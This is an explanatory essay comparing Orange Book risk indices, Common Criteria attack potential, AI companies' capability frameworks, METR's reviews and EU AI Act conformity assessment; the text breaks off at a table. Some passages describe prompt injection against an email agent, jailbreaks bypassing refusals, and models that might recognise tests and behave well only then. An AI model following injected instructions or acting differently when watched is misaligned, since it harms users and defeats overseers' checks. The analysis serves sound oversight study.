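The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to develop models on a time-sharing system. Analysts would then apply the models to Top Secret data, as Lipner describes. This is an ideal setting for a Trojan horse, because people who may not see the data write the programs that process it. Two Navy specialists, Landwehr and Lubbes, in *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, add that the data had no categories. So *u* = 3, *d* = 5, and

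risk index = 5 − 3 = 2,

which calls for B2 in either kind of environment.

Lipner also associates this system with class B2. The Air Force had bought a version of Multics with added security labels for the system, and a 1982 draft of the Orange Book used that version as its example of B2. Multics later completed a B2 evaluation.

However, the match is weak evidence that B2 was enough. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had persuaded the data centre to buy Multics, became deputy director of the Computer Security Center and is listed first among the people who formulated the Yellow Book's requirements. So the rule's designers probably knew which level it should require for this machine.

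The same arithmetic shows why the Military Airlift Command's request was harder to meet. If its classified missions were Secret, sharing a machine with uncleared users gave an index of 3, which required B3 in an open environment. The 1982 draft's example of a B3 system was the rebuilt Multics, which was unfinished.

### What the index left out

Landwehr and Lubbes thought a draft of the rule was too simple because it did not distinguish users who could only read a screen from users who could write and run programs. They added three ratings, each from 1 to 3, for the user's terminal, the connection to the main computer and what the system let the user do. A table gave a class for each combination of the ratings' sum and the clearance gap.

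Landwehr and Lubbes' main example is an imaginary ship-tracking system. It holds Top Secret data in several categories (*d* = 7), and some subscribers have only Secret clearances (*u* = 3). The gap is 4, for which the Yellow Book requires A1 in an open environment. But these subscribers can't send the computer anything, and they receive reports over a one-way link on terminals that only display them. The three ratings therefore add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and Landwehr and Lubbes' table gives B2.

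Suppose the subscribers ask for personal computers. The sum becomes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the system needs B3. If they are also allowed to submit their own queries over a live network, the sum is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and the system needs A1. The system's sponsor can use these sums to estimate how much extra security each convenience would require.

Landwehr and Lubbes filled in the table by working through examples and consulting existing directives, so it rests on expert judgement, as the Yellow Book's table does. They conceded that nobody had drawn a rigorous line between submitting transactions and programming, and advised giving doubtful cases the higher rating.

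### Grading the attacker

Clearances are of little use for rating a product sold to the public. Anyone can get a bank card, for example, including a thief with laboratory equipment. The Common Criteria therefore grade the attacker a product must resist. Evaluators following the Common Criteria (2022) methodology work out the attack potential needed to exploit a flaw from five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment.

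Each factor adds points to a total, and a higher total means a harder attack. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares the general method with a variant for smartcards. In the general method, taking more than six months adds 19 points, while needing several kinds of expert adds only 8.

For smartcards, evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, then add the two scores. A card with a total below 16 gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 means enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 means moderate, and 31 or more means high.

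Suppose the easiest attack on a card took several experts more than four months to find, using several custom-built instruments. That scores 7 + 6 + 7 = 20 points. The experts then publish a script that lets an amateur repeat the attack in under a day with standard equipment, which adds 3 + 2 = 5 points. The total is 25, so the card counts as resistant to moderate attackers, although almost anyone could now break it with the script. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) says that publishing a script makes an attack much easier to repeat, but it still adds the two scores.

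O'Donoghue sees further problems with using the smartcard method for other products. The method concentrates on physical attacks, whereas connected devices mostly face remote ones, and it barely covers attacks that combine several flaws. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes. If an agent can do in a day what used to take an expert months, the score for the same flaw drops, and an unchanged product could lose its rating.

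### Basic, substantial and high

A score for attack potential measures how strong an attacker a product can resist, but not how strong an attacker its buyers should expect. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor or the writers of a protection profile choose what strength of attacker to plan for. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) creates three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high) and requires the chosen level to match the risk of the product's intended use, judged by the probability and impact of an incident.

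The basic level covers known, simple risks, and Eurosmart (2019), an industry association, notes that vendors may assess themselves here. The substantial level is meant to protect against attackers with limited skills and resources, and the high level against state-of-the-art attacks by well-resourced attackers.

In 2024 the European Union adopted EUCC, a certification scheme under the act, based on the Common Criteria. EUCC has only two assurance levels, substantial and high, and a product's level depends on how thoroughly the evaluators looked for vulnerabilities. A product need only resist enhanced-basic attackers to be certified as high, the same standard as EAL4, so buyers still need to read the certificate to learn which attackers the evaluators considered.

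The act's principle covers far more kinds of risk than the Yellow Book did. But it contains no table, and two careful people could choose different levels for the same product. Officials using the Yellow Book would rarely have disagreed about the class.

### Would the old rule work for AI?

The Yellow Book could be short because its index dealt with one kind of harm, the disclosure of secrets, and others had already done most of the assessment it relied on. The government had ranked documents by the damage a leak would do, and people by how thoroughly investigators had checked them. Officials also knew where the system would run and who would use it. The 1990 *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* describes accreditation as approval to operate in a specific environment, against a defined threat and with stated interconnections.

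Subtraction treats every step on the scales as equal, so the DoD Computer Security Center had to make an exception. Confidential users on a system with Secret data give an index of 1, which calls for B1. Users with no clearance who are allowed to see sensitive unclassified papers, on a system with Confidential data, also give an index of 1, but the Center required B2.

A general-purpose AI model might help a criminal write malware, give a patient bad advice or leak a company's records, and no single ranking covers all three kinds of harm. Tests can rank models on one kind, for example by showing that one model is better than another at finding software flaws. But a model's knowledge carries no labels like the classifications that officials gave documents before they went into the machine. Members of the public have no clearances either, so every public chatbot would score 0 for its users.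 The condition on deployment is the hardest to meet, because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will build with it. If the developer publishes the weights, it won't know who the users are either.

Attack potential suits public products better because it can be assessed without information about users. Red-teamers could report, for example, that a model's safeguards withstood three experts for two weeks. But a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, may take weeks to find and seconds to copy, so adding the two efforts together would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Attack potential also doesn't measure the harm a model does by mistake.

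The Yellow Book's conditions do hold for some uses of AI, such as the agent from the previous section that answers customers' email. The Yellow Book's designers never considered such agents, but the rule applies almost as it stands if leaks are the only concern. Customer records are sensitive but unclassified, so *d* = 1. Anyone can email the agent, and nobody reviews the messages before it reads them, so all those strangers count as users, with *u* = 0. The index is therefore 1, and the software around the model would need at least B1, with labels and mandatory access control. If the same agent could read Secret files, the index would be 3 and the class B3.

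The definition of a user is the most useful part of the rule here, because a stranger can hide instructions in an email and trick the agent into following them, an attack known as *prompt injection*. An official who counted only the company's own staff as users would miss this risk.

### A two-factor rule for AI

A rule for AI could keep the subtraction and use a separate pair of scales for each kind of harm. The scales below are invented for illustration. The first pair, for misuse, compares what the model can do with who has access to it. The second, for accidents, compares what an agent could damage with how closely people supervise it.

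| Rating | Capability: worst help the model can give | Access: least trusted user | Stakes: worst result of an agent's mistake | Oversight of the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No more than a web search | Anonymous member of the public | Trivial and reversible | Nobody checks its actions |
| 1 | Saves an expert time | Customer with a verified identity | Costly for the operator | Someone checks a sample afterwards |
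| 2 | Lets an amateur do an expert's work | Vetted professional whose use is logged | Serious harm to individuals | Someone approves each action |
| 3 | Goes beyond what expert teams can do | Screened employee in a secure facility | Deaths on a large scale | The agent only advises, and people act |

The two indices are

misuse index = capability − access, and

accident index = stakes − oversight,

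with any negative result counted as 0. The higher index would set the requirement, much as Landwehr and Lubbes let the riskiest group of users decide the class for a whole system.

A chatbot that lets amateurs do an expert's work has a misuse index of 2 if it is open to everyone, and 0 if only vetted professionals can use it. If the email agent could expose medical records, its accident index would be 2 with nobody checking and 0 with a person approving every message. As in the Yellow Book, though, the review has to be reliable, and someone who approves hundreds of messages a day probably won't read them properly.

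The accident index would be easier to apply because an operator can judge most of the stakes from the agent's permissions and can observe how much checking takes place. Capability has to be estimated from tests, which can miss abilities that better prompting or new tools would bring out, so a model's rating might rise after release. The capability levels that AI companies set for themselves could serve as the scale for that rating, and the EU AI Act's risk categories, which depend largely on intended use, could help in rating the stakes.

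The DoD Computer Security Center recognised that the number of users also matters, and advised a higher class for systems with many users at the lowest clearance. If a safeguard fails once in a million requests, it would fail 100 times a day on a public chatbot that handles 100 million requests a day, but only once in nearly three years for an operator that handles a thousand a day.

The hardest part would be writing the table that turns an index into a requirement. An Orange Book class covered both a system's protections and the depth of the evaluation, but an AI Assurance Level grades only the audit. So for each index, the table would have to specify both what the auditors must find and how sure they must be of it.

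At the top of the scale, the right entry may again be "none adequate". An anonymous public service with a capability rating of 3 would have a misuse index of 3, and even an AAL-4 audit could not show how the model would respond to untested requests. The developer would then have to restrict access to the model.

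## How do AI companies' capability levels differ from assurance levels?

AI companies already use one of the four scales in that rule, the scale for capability. Leading developers publish policies that name the abilities they would consider dangerous in a model and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about them, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each threshold in such a policy is a *capability level*. It measures a hazard, so a higher level means a more dangerous model, whereas a higher Orange Book class meant a more trustworthy product.

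### Danger, protection and evidence

Companies attach a *safeguard standard* to each capability level. The standard sets out the protections a model at that level must have, such as filters on its answers or guards against theft of its weights. An assurance level would grade how thoroughly anyone had checked that the model is at the stated capability level and that the protections work.

Two companies could each announce that their model is below the threshold for biological weapons. One might have had two employees ask its model a hundred textbook questions. The other might have hired outside biologists, who spent three months trying to get dangerous help from its model with the refusals switched off. The two models would have the same capability level and need the same safeguards, but a buyer would have much better reason to believe the company that hired the biologists.

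Write *c* for the capability level a company assigns to its model and *S*(*c*) for the safeguards required at that level. The company is then making two claims:

the model's true capability is no higher than *c*, and

the safeguards in place meet *S*(*c*).

Claims about a model's capability level need evidence from capability tests, while claims about its safeguards need evidence from attacks on the filters. If a company places a model at level *c* when its true level is *c* + 1, the model may have too little protection even if the company fully meets *S*(*c*), the safeguard requirements for level *c*.

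### The frameworks in force in December 2026

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The company called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. The name referred only to the protection a model needed, not to how safe it had been proven to be.

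Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

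Anthropic has a lower threshold for known ("non-novel") chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for novel ones. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its April change log that this means compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic's staff write the Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers.

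Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a High and a Critical threshold. According to the definitions quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one could open up unprecedented new ones. In biology, for example, a High model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

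OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable ones are available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations, has a chapter on input from external experts.

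Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection, in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The April revision added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and a stricter standard for protecting weights, called Security Level 2+ (Google DeepMind, 2025, April update).

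According to the document tracker ConductAtlas, a designated internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. The company promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

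The table compares these frameworks with the Orange Book.

| Framework | How dangerous could it be? | What protection does it need? | How well has anyone checked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange Book, with the Yellow Book | Risk index, based on the data and the users | The security features of the required class | The assurance requirements of the same class, applied by government evaluators |
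| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons and for faster AI research | Safeguards against misuse and theft; a roadmap of goals; recommendations to the industry | No grade; company Risk Reports, some with outside reviews |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical, in three areas | Safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical | No grade; internal review, with outside tests at OpenAI's discretion |
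| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Limits on misuse and security levels for the weights | No grade; an internal body approves a safety case |

The AI Assurance Levels would fill only the last column, where the companies have no grades.

OpenAI requires the safeguards on a High model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so they commit the company to little. Without a stated level, the framework would let a company call its filters sufficient because they passed its own tests, or because skilled outsiders spent months trying to break them and failed.

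### Two judgements about biological weapons

In its September 2026 system card (a published report on a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower weapons threshold. In November, it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

The judgement about Mythos 5.2 needs more assurance. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as dangerous and applied stricter safeguards. If that was a mistake, some biologists face needless refusals, whereas a mistake about Mythos 5.2 exposes the public to a model with too little protection. A company can sensibly apply safeguards on a suspicion, but it should want strong evidence before deciding that a model doesn't need them.

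Some of the evidence on the lower threshold comes from *uplift trials*, which compare how people perform with and without a model's help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had seen concerning results in such trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Hong and colleagues had reported a more reassuring result in February, from a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, about a year before Opus 5.5.

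Evidence about novel weapons is harder to get because nobody can responsibly run a trial in which people try to make one. Evaluators have to infer the danger from safer tasks that need some of the same skills. Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises Anthropic, agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of this threshold in May, to make it "better track the threat model of concern", and published a marked-up copy of the policy showing what changed. Anyone comparing the November judgement with one from before May has to first check whether the two definitions cover the same abilities.

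In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: vetting users, screening requests and answers in real time with automatic classifiers, reviewing conversations afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. In August 2026 it disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months without anyone at the company noticing, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its estimate of the past risk from non-novel weapons, though not above "low". Someone reading the policy during those months could not have known that the models had less protection than the company believed.

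Anthropic has since reported progress in testing the classifiers. In February it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe how it built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. It considered the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. METR's reviews that autumn covered misalignment and AI research but not biology.

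### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section on this risk concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2", and works much like a safety case. It makes eight claims, including that

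- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm in expectation;
- severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
- Anthropic's safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment that affects everything.

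To support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it had trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and still behave badly outside testing.

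Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

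A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still learn little from the assessment behind it. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% confident that the risk is low. Suppose also that the company's assessment always returns "low" when the risk is low, but returns "low" in 80% of cases when the risk is high. After reading that the risk is low, the reviewer's confidence should be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 92%.

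The assessment has added two percentage points. If it missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same verdict would raise the reviewer's confidence to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99%.

These figures are invented, but METR had this kind of doubt. The reviewer's best guess is "low" in both cases, so a reader who saw only the conclusion could not tell a thorough assessment from one that would almost always give a reassuring result.

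METR's reason for agreeing may also not last. A model that cannot do much harm is safe whether or not its aims are good, but the next model may be able to do more. Anthropic would then need good evidence about the model's aims or about its own safeguards, the two areas where METR found the case weaker. METR had already relied on evidence that is of limited use for future models in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It gave weight to the weeks the model had already been in public use without an incident, which is evidence that no model can have before its release.

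The October review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas an auditor at AAL-1 would at least test the models and interview staff. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space, and that it would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

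In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a high-access assessment, the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But they disputed the capability level, because they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher, finding that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

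METR's readers could not check much of the November work for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Orange Book evaluators also read source code that the public never saw. But they worked for the government and published a class with a fixed meaning, while METR's readers have to judge from the report's prose how much METR could check.

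*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Gyges is right that the comparison fails, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to reconcile with its reviews, which have repeatedly and publicly found Anthropic's reasoning inadequate, though METR can't stop a release.

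### Should companies set their own levels?

Companies can change their levels quickly when a new danger appears. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force in less than five months of 2026, whereas the Orange Book's 1985 text remained in use for more than a decade. A few years ago, most standards committees would have thought it far-fetched to set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By November, METR and Anthropic were arguing about whether real models had crossed such a threshold.

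The companies also have the experts and the access. Their staff can test a model during training, remove its safeguards and read every log, but outsiders, including the government bodies that benchmark models, mostly see what a company lets them see. Anthropic itself found and published the eleven-month gap.

Amodei's defence is that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". He points to costly decisions such as strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos. In November, Anthropic also activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports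 that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

But a company that sets its own levels also judges whether it has reached them, even though a "yes" could delay a product. This matters most when test results are unclear, as they increasingly are, because the answer then depends more on who is judging. When Anthropic decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research at the time, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

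A company can also change the rule. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months for the fair reason that rushing makes tests worse. In May 2025, eight days before it launched the first model under its next security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. The February 2026 rewrite of its policy went further. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the rewrite abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also sees flexibility as the policy's basic principle, but says the change broke a promise that people had relied on when making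 important decisions.

OpenAI has loosened its rules too. Before April 2025, it ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it could release a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. With a clause like this, the least careful competitor can affect how much protection other companies provide.

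Under the Common Criteria, a vendor that narrows its security target may need a re-evaluation to keep its certificate. Capability levels carry no such certificate, so an AI company can rewrite them without outside approval, though it may face criticism, as Anthropic did.

According to GovAI, California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act all drew on these voluntary policies. Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. If so, regulators who enforce the framework will hold Anthropic to a weaker standard than the one it set voluntarily.

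## How does conformity assessment under the EU AI Act compare?

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, binds anyone who sells AI in the European Union, and companies can't rewrite it as they can their own capability levels. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A *system* here is a product that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A *model* is the neural network inside it, which may also power many other products.

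The main check on systems is *conformity assessment*, which a system either passes or fails. Before a system goes on sale, its *provider* (the company that markets it under its own name) has to show that the system meets a list of legal requirements. Some providers may do this alone, while others need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that an EU member state has designated for this work.

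### Which systems need an assessment

Only high-risk AI systems need a conformity assessment under the Act, and a system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. The second route is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

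| Category | Example | What the Act demands | Who checks before sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | A system that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it | Nobody |
| High-risk, biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Remote face recognition | All the high-risk requirements | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has fully applied official standards |
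| High-risk, other sensitive uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | CV screening | The same requirements | The provider alone |
| High-risk, regulated products (Annex I) | AI in a medical device | The same requirements, alongside the product's own law | Whoever the product's law names, often a notified body |
| Transparency duties | A chatbot | The provider must make clear that users are dealing with AI | Nobody |
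| Everything else | A spam filter | Almost nothing specific | Nobody |

A provider can take its system out of Annex III by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout could qualify, but one that ranks applicants could not, because it influences who gets the job. The provider makes this judgement itself, writes it down and registers the system in an EU database. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification around the time the Act was amended in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

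### A CV-screening tool

A vendor whose tool reads job applications and ranks the candidates, for example, has to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. It must also check its training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, give employers clear instructions, and design the tool to keep logs and let a person overrule it. The tool has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor also needs a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

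These requirements leave a good deal open. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 21 of every 100 equally qualified women. The ratio is

21 ÷ 30 = 0.7.

American guidelines of 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The AI Act requires the vendor to look for such a gap and reduce it but sets no threshold, so the vendor has to decide what gap is acceptable and defend that decision if an authority asks.

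The vendor then assesses the tool under Annex VI, the procedure called *internal control*. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the tool match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that EU law requires on many products, and registers the tool in the EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years.

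No outside assessor has to review the tool before employers start using it. National authorities can demand the documentation afterwards, and for most breaches they can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reproduction of the amended law.

An employer could also use a general-purpose chatbot instead of a vendor's product to rank its applicants. Because this gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties above. To meet them, it would need information that only the chatbot's developer has. The developer normally has to cooperate, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer who ignores that condition will find it hard to write honest technical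 documentation without the developer's help.

### A remote biometric identification system

A second vendor sells software that compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people. The Act bans police from most real-time use of such systems in public places. Suppose instead that a football stadium's operator wants to use the software to recognise fans it has banned, and that data protection law allows this.

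The requirements are the same as for the CV tool, but an outsider may now have to check that the vendor meets them. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online guide to the Act, a vendor that has fully applied official standards covering the requirements may choose between internal control, in which it checks its own compliance, and assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the vendor has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

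Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first examines the vendor's quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the vendor's training and testing data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out its own. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient and it has given reasons.

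If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for at most four years for an Annex III system. If it fails because of its training data, the vendor has to retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the vendor to check that it still follows its own procedures, and may retest the system. The only visible sign of the notified body's involvement is its identification number next to the CE marking.

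The vendor normally chooses and pays its own notified body. If the customer is a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. The 2026 amendments added another exception, for a vendor that builds its system on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office is then responsible for any outside assessment, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf, still at the vendor's expense.

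### What counts as a new system

A certificate or declaration lasts only until the provider makes a *substantial modification*, after which the provider must repeat the conformity assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

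Suppose the CV vendor wrote in its original documentation that it would retrain the tool every month on new applications and keep the shortlisting ratio above a stated value. Monthly retraining within that limit is not a substantial modification. If the vendor starts selling the tool to decide who gets promoted, the tool's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. Replacing the underlying language model is harder to classify, because the vendor has to work out whether the replacement affects compliance.

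The biometric vendor has to tell its notified body about any change that could matter, and the notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. The CV vendor decides for itself whether a change matters, although it would have to spend time and money if it decided that one did. Both can change their systems more freely than a vendor with a Common Criteria certificate, which covers only the evaluated configuration.

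### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, write them at the European Commission's request through a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks that a finished standard accurately reflects the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

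Without standards, the CV vendor has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The biometric vendor has more at stake, because a complete set of standards would let it avoid the notified body. From the standpoint of assurance, it is odd that the Act makes outside assessment optional when such standards exist, since published standards should make that assessment easier and more consistent.

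The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides in a Council of the EU working document. In October 2025 the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, decided to skip the formal final vote on a draft if its public consultation went well. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they called this exceptional and temporary, and promised to address comments from the consultation in the next version of each standard. Providers may therefore have to work to standards with known problems until the next versions are published.

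The first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but most of the published ones were not written to support the Act.

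EN 18286 helps both vendors less than its status suggests. It covers how a company organises its work, but the biometric vendor needs standards for requirements on the system itself, such as data, oversight and accuracy. The vendor would still need a notified body if it applied for an assessment today.

Another standard, prEN 18285, is meant to guide the notified bodies. The German engineering association VDE describes it as a framework that sets out assessment phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence required for each part of the Act. It could lead different notified bodies to examine similar systems to a similar depth, which the Act itself does little to ensure.

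The process has also drawn complaints about secrecy. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on JTC 21. In November, the Ombudsman called on the Commission to act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Notified bodies and the new dates

The missing standards led the EU to postpone the high-risk rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities and the conformity assessment framework.

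| Rules | Original date | Date as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
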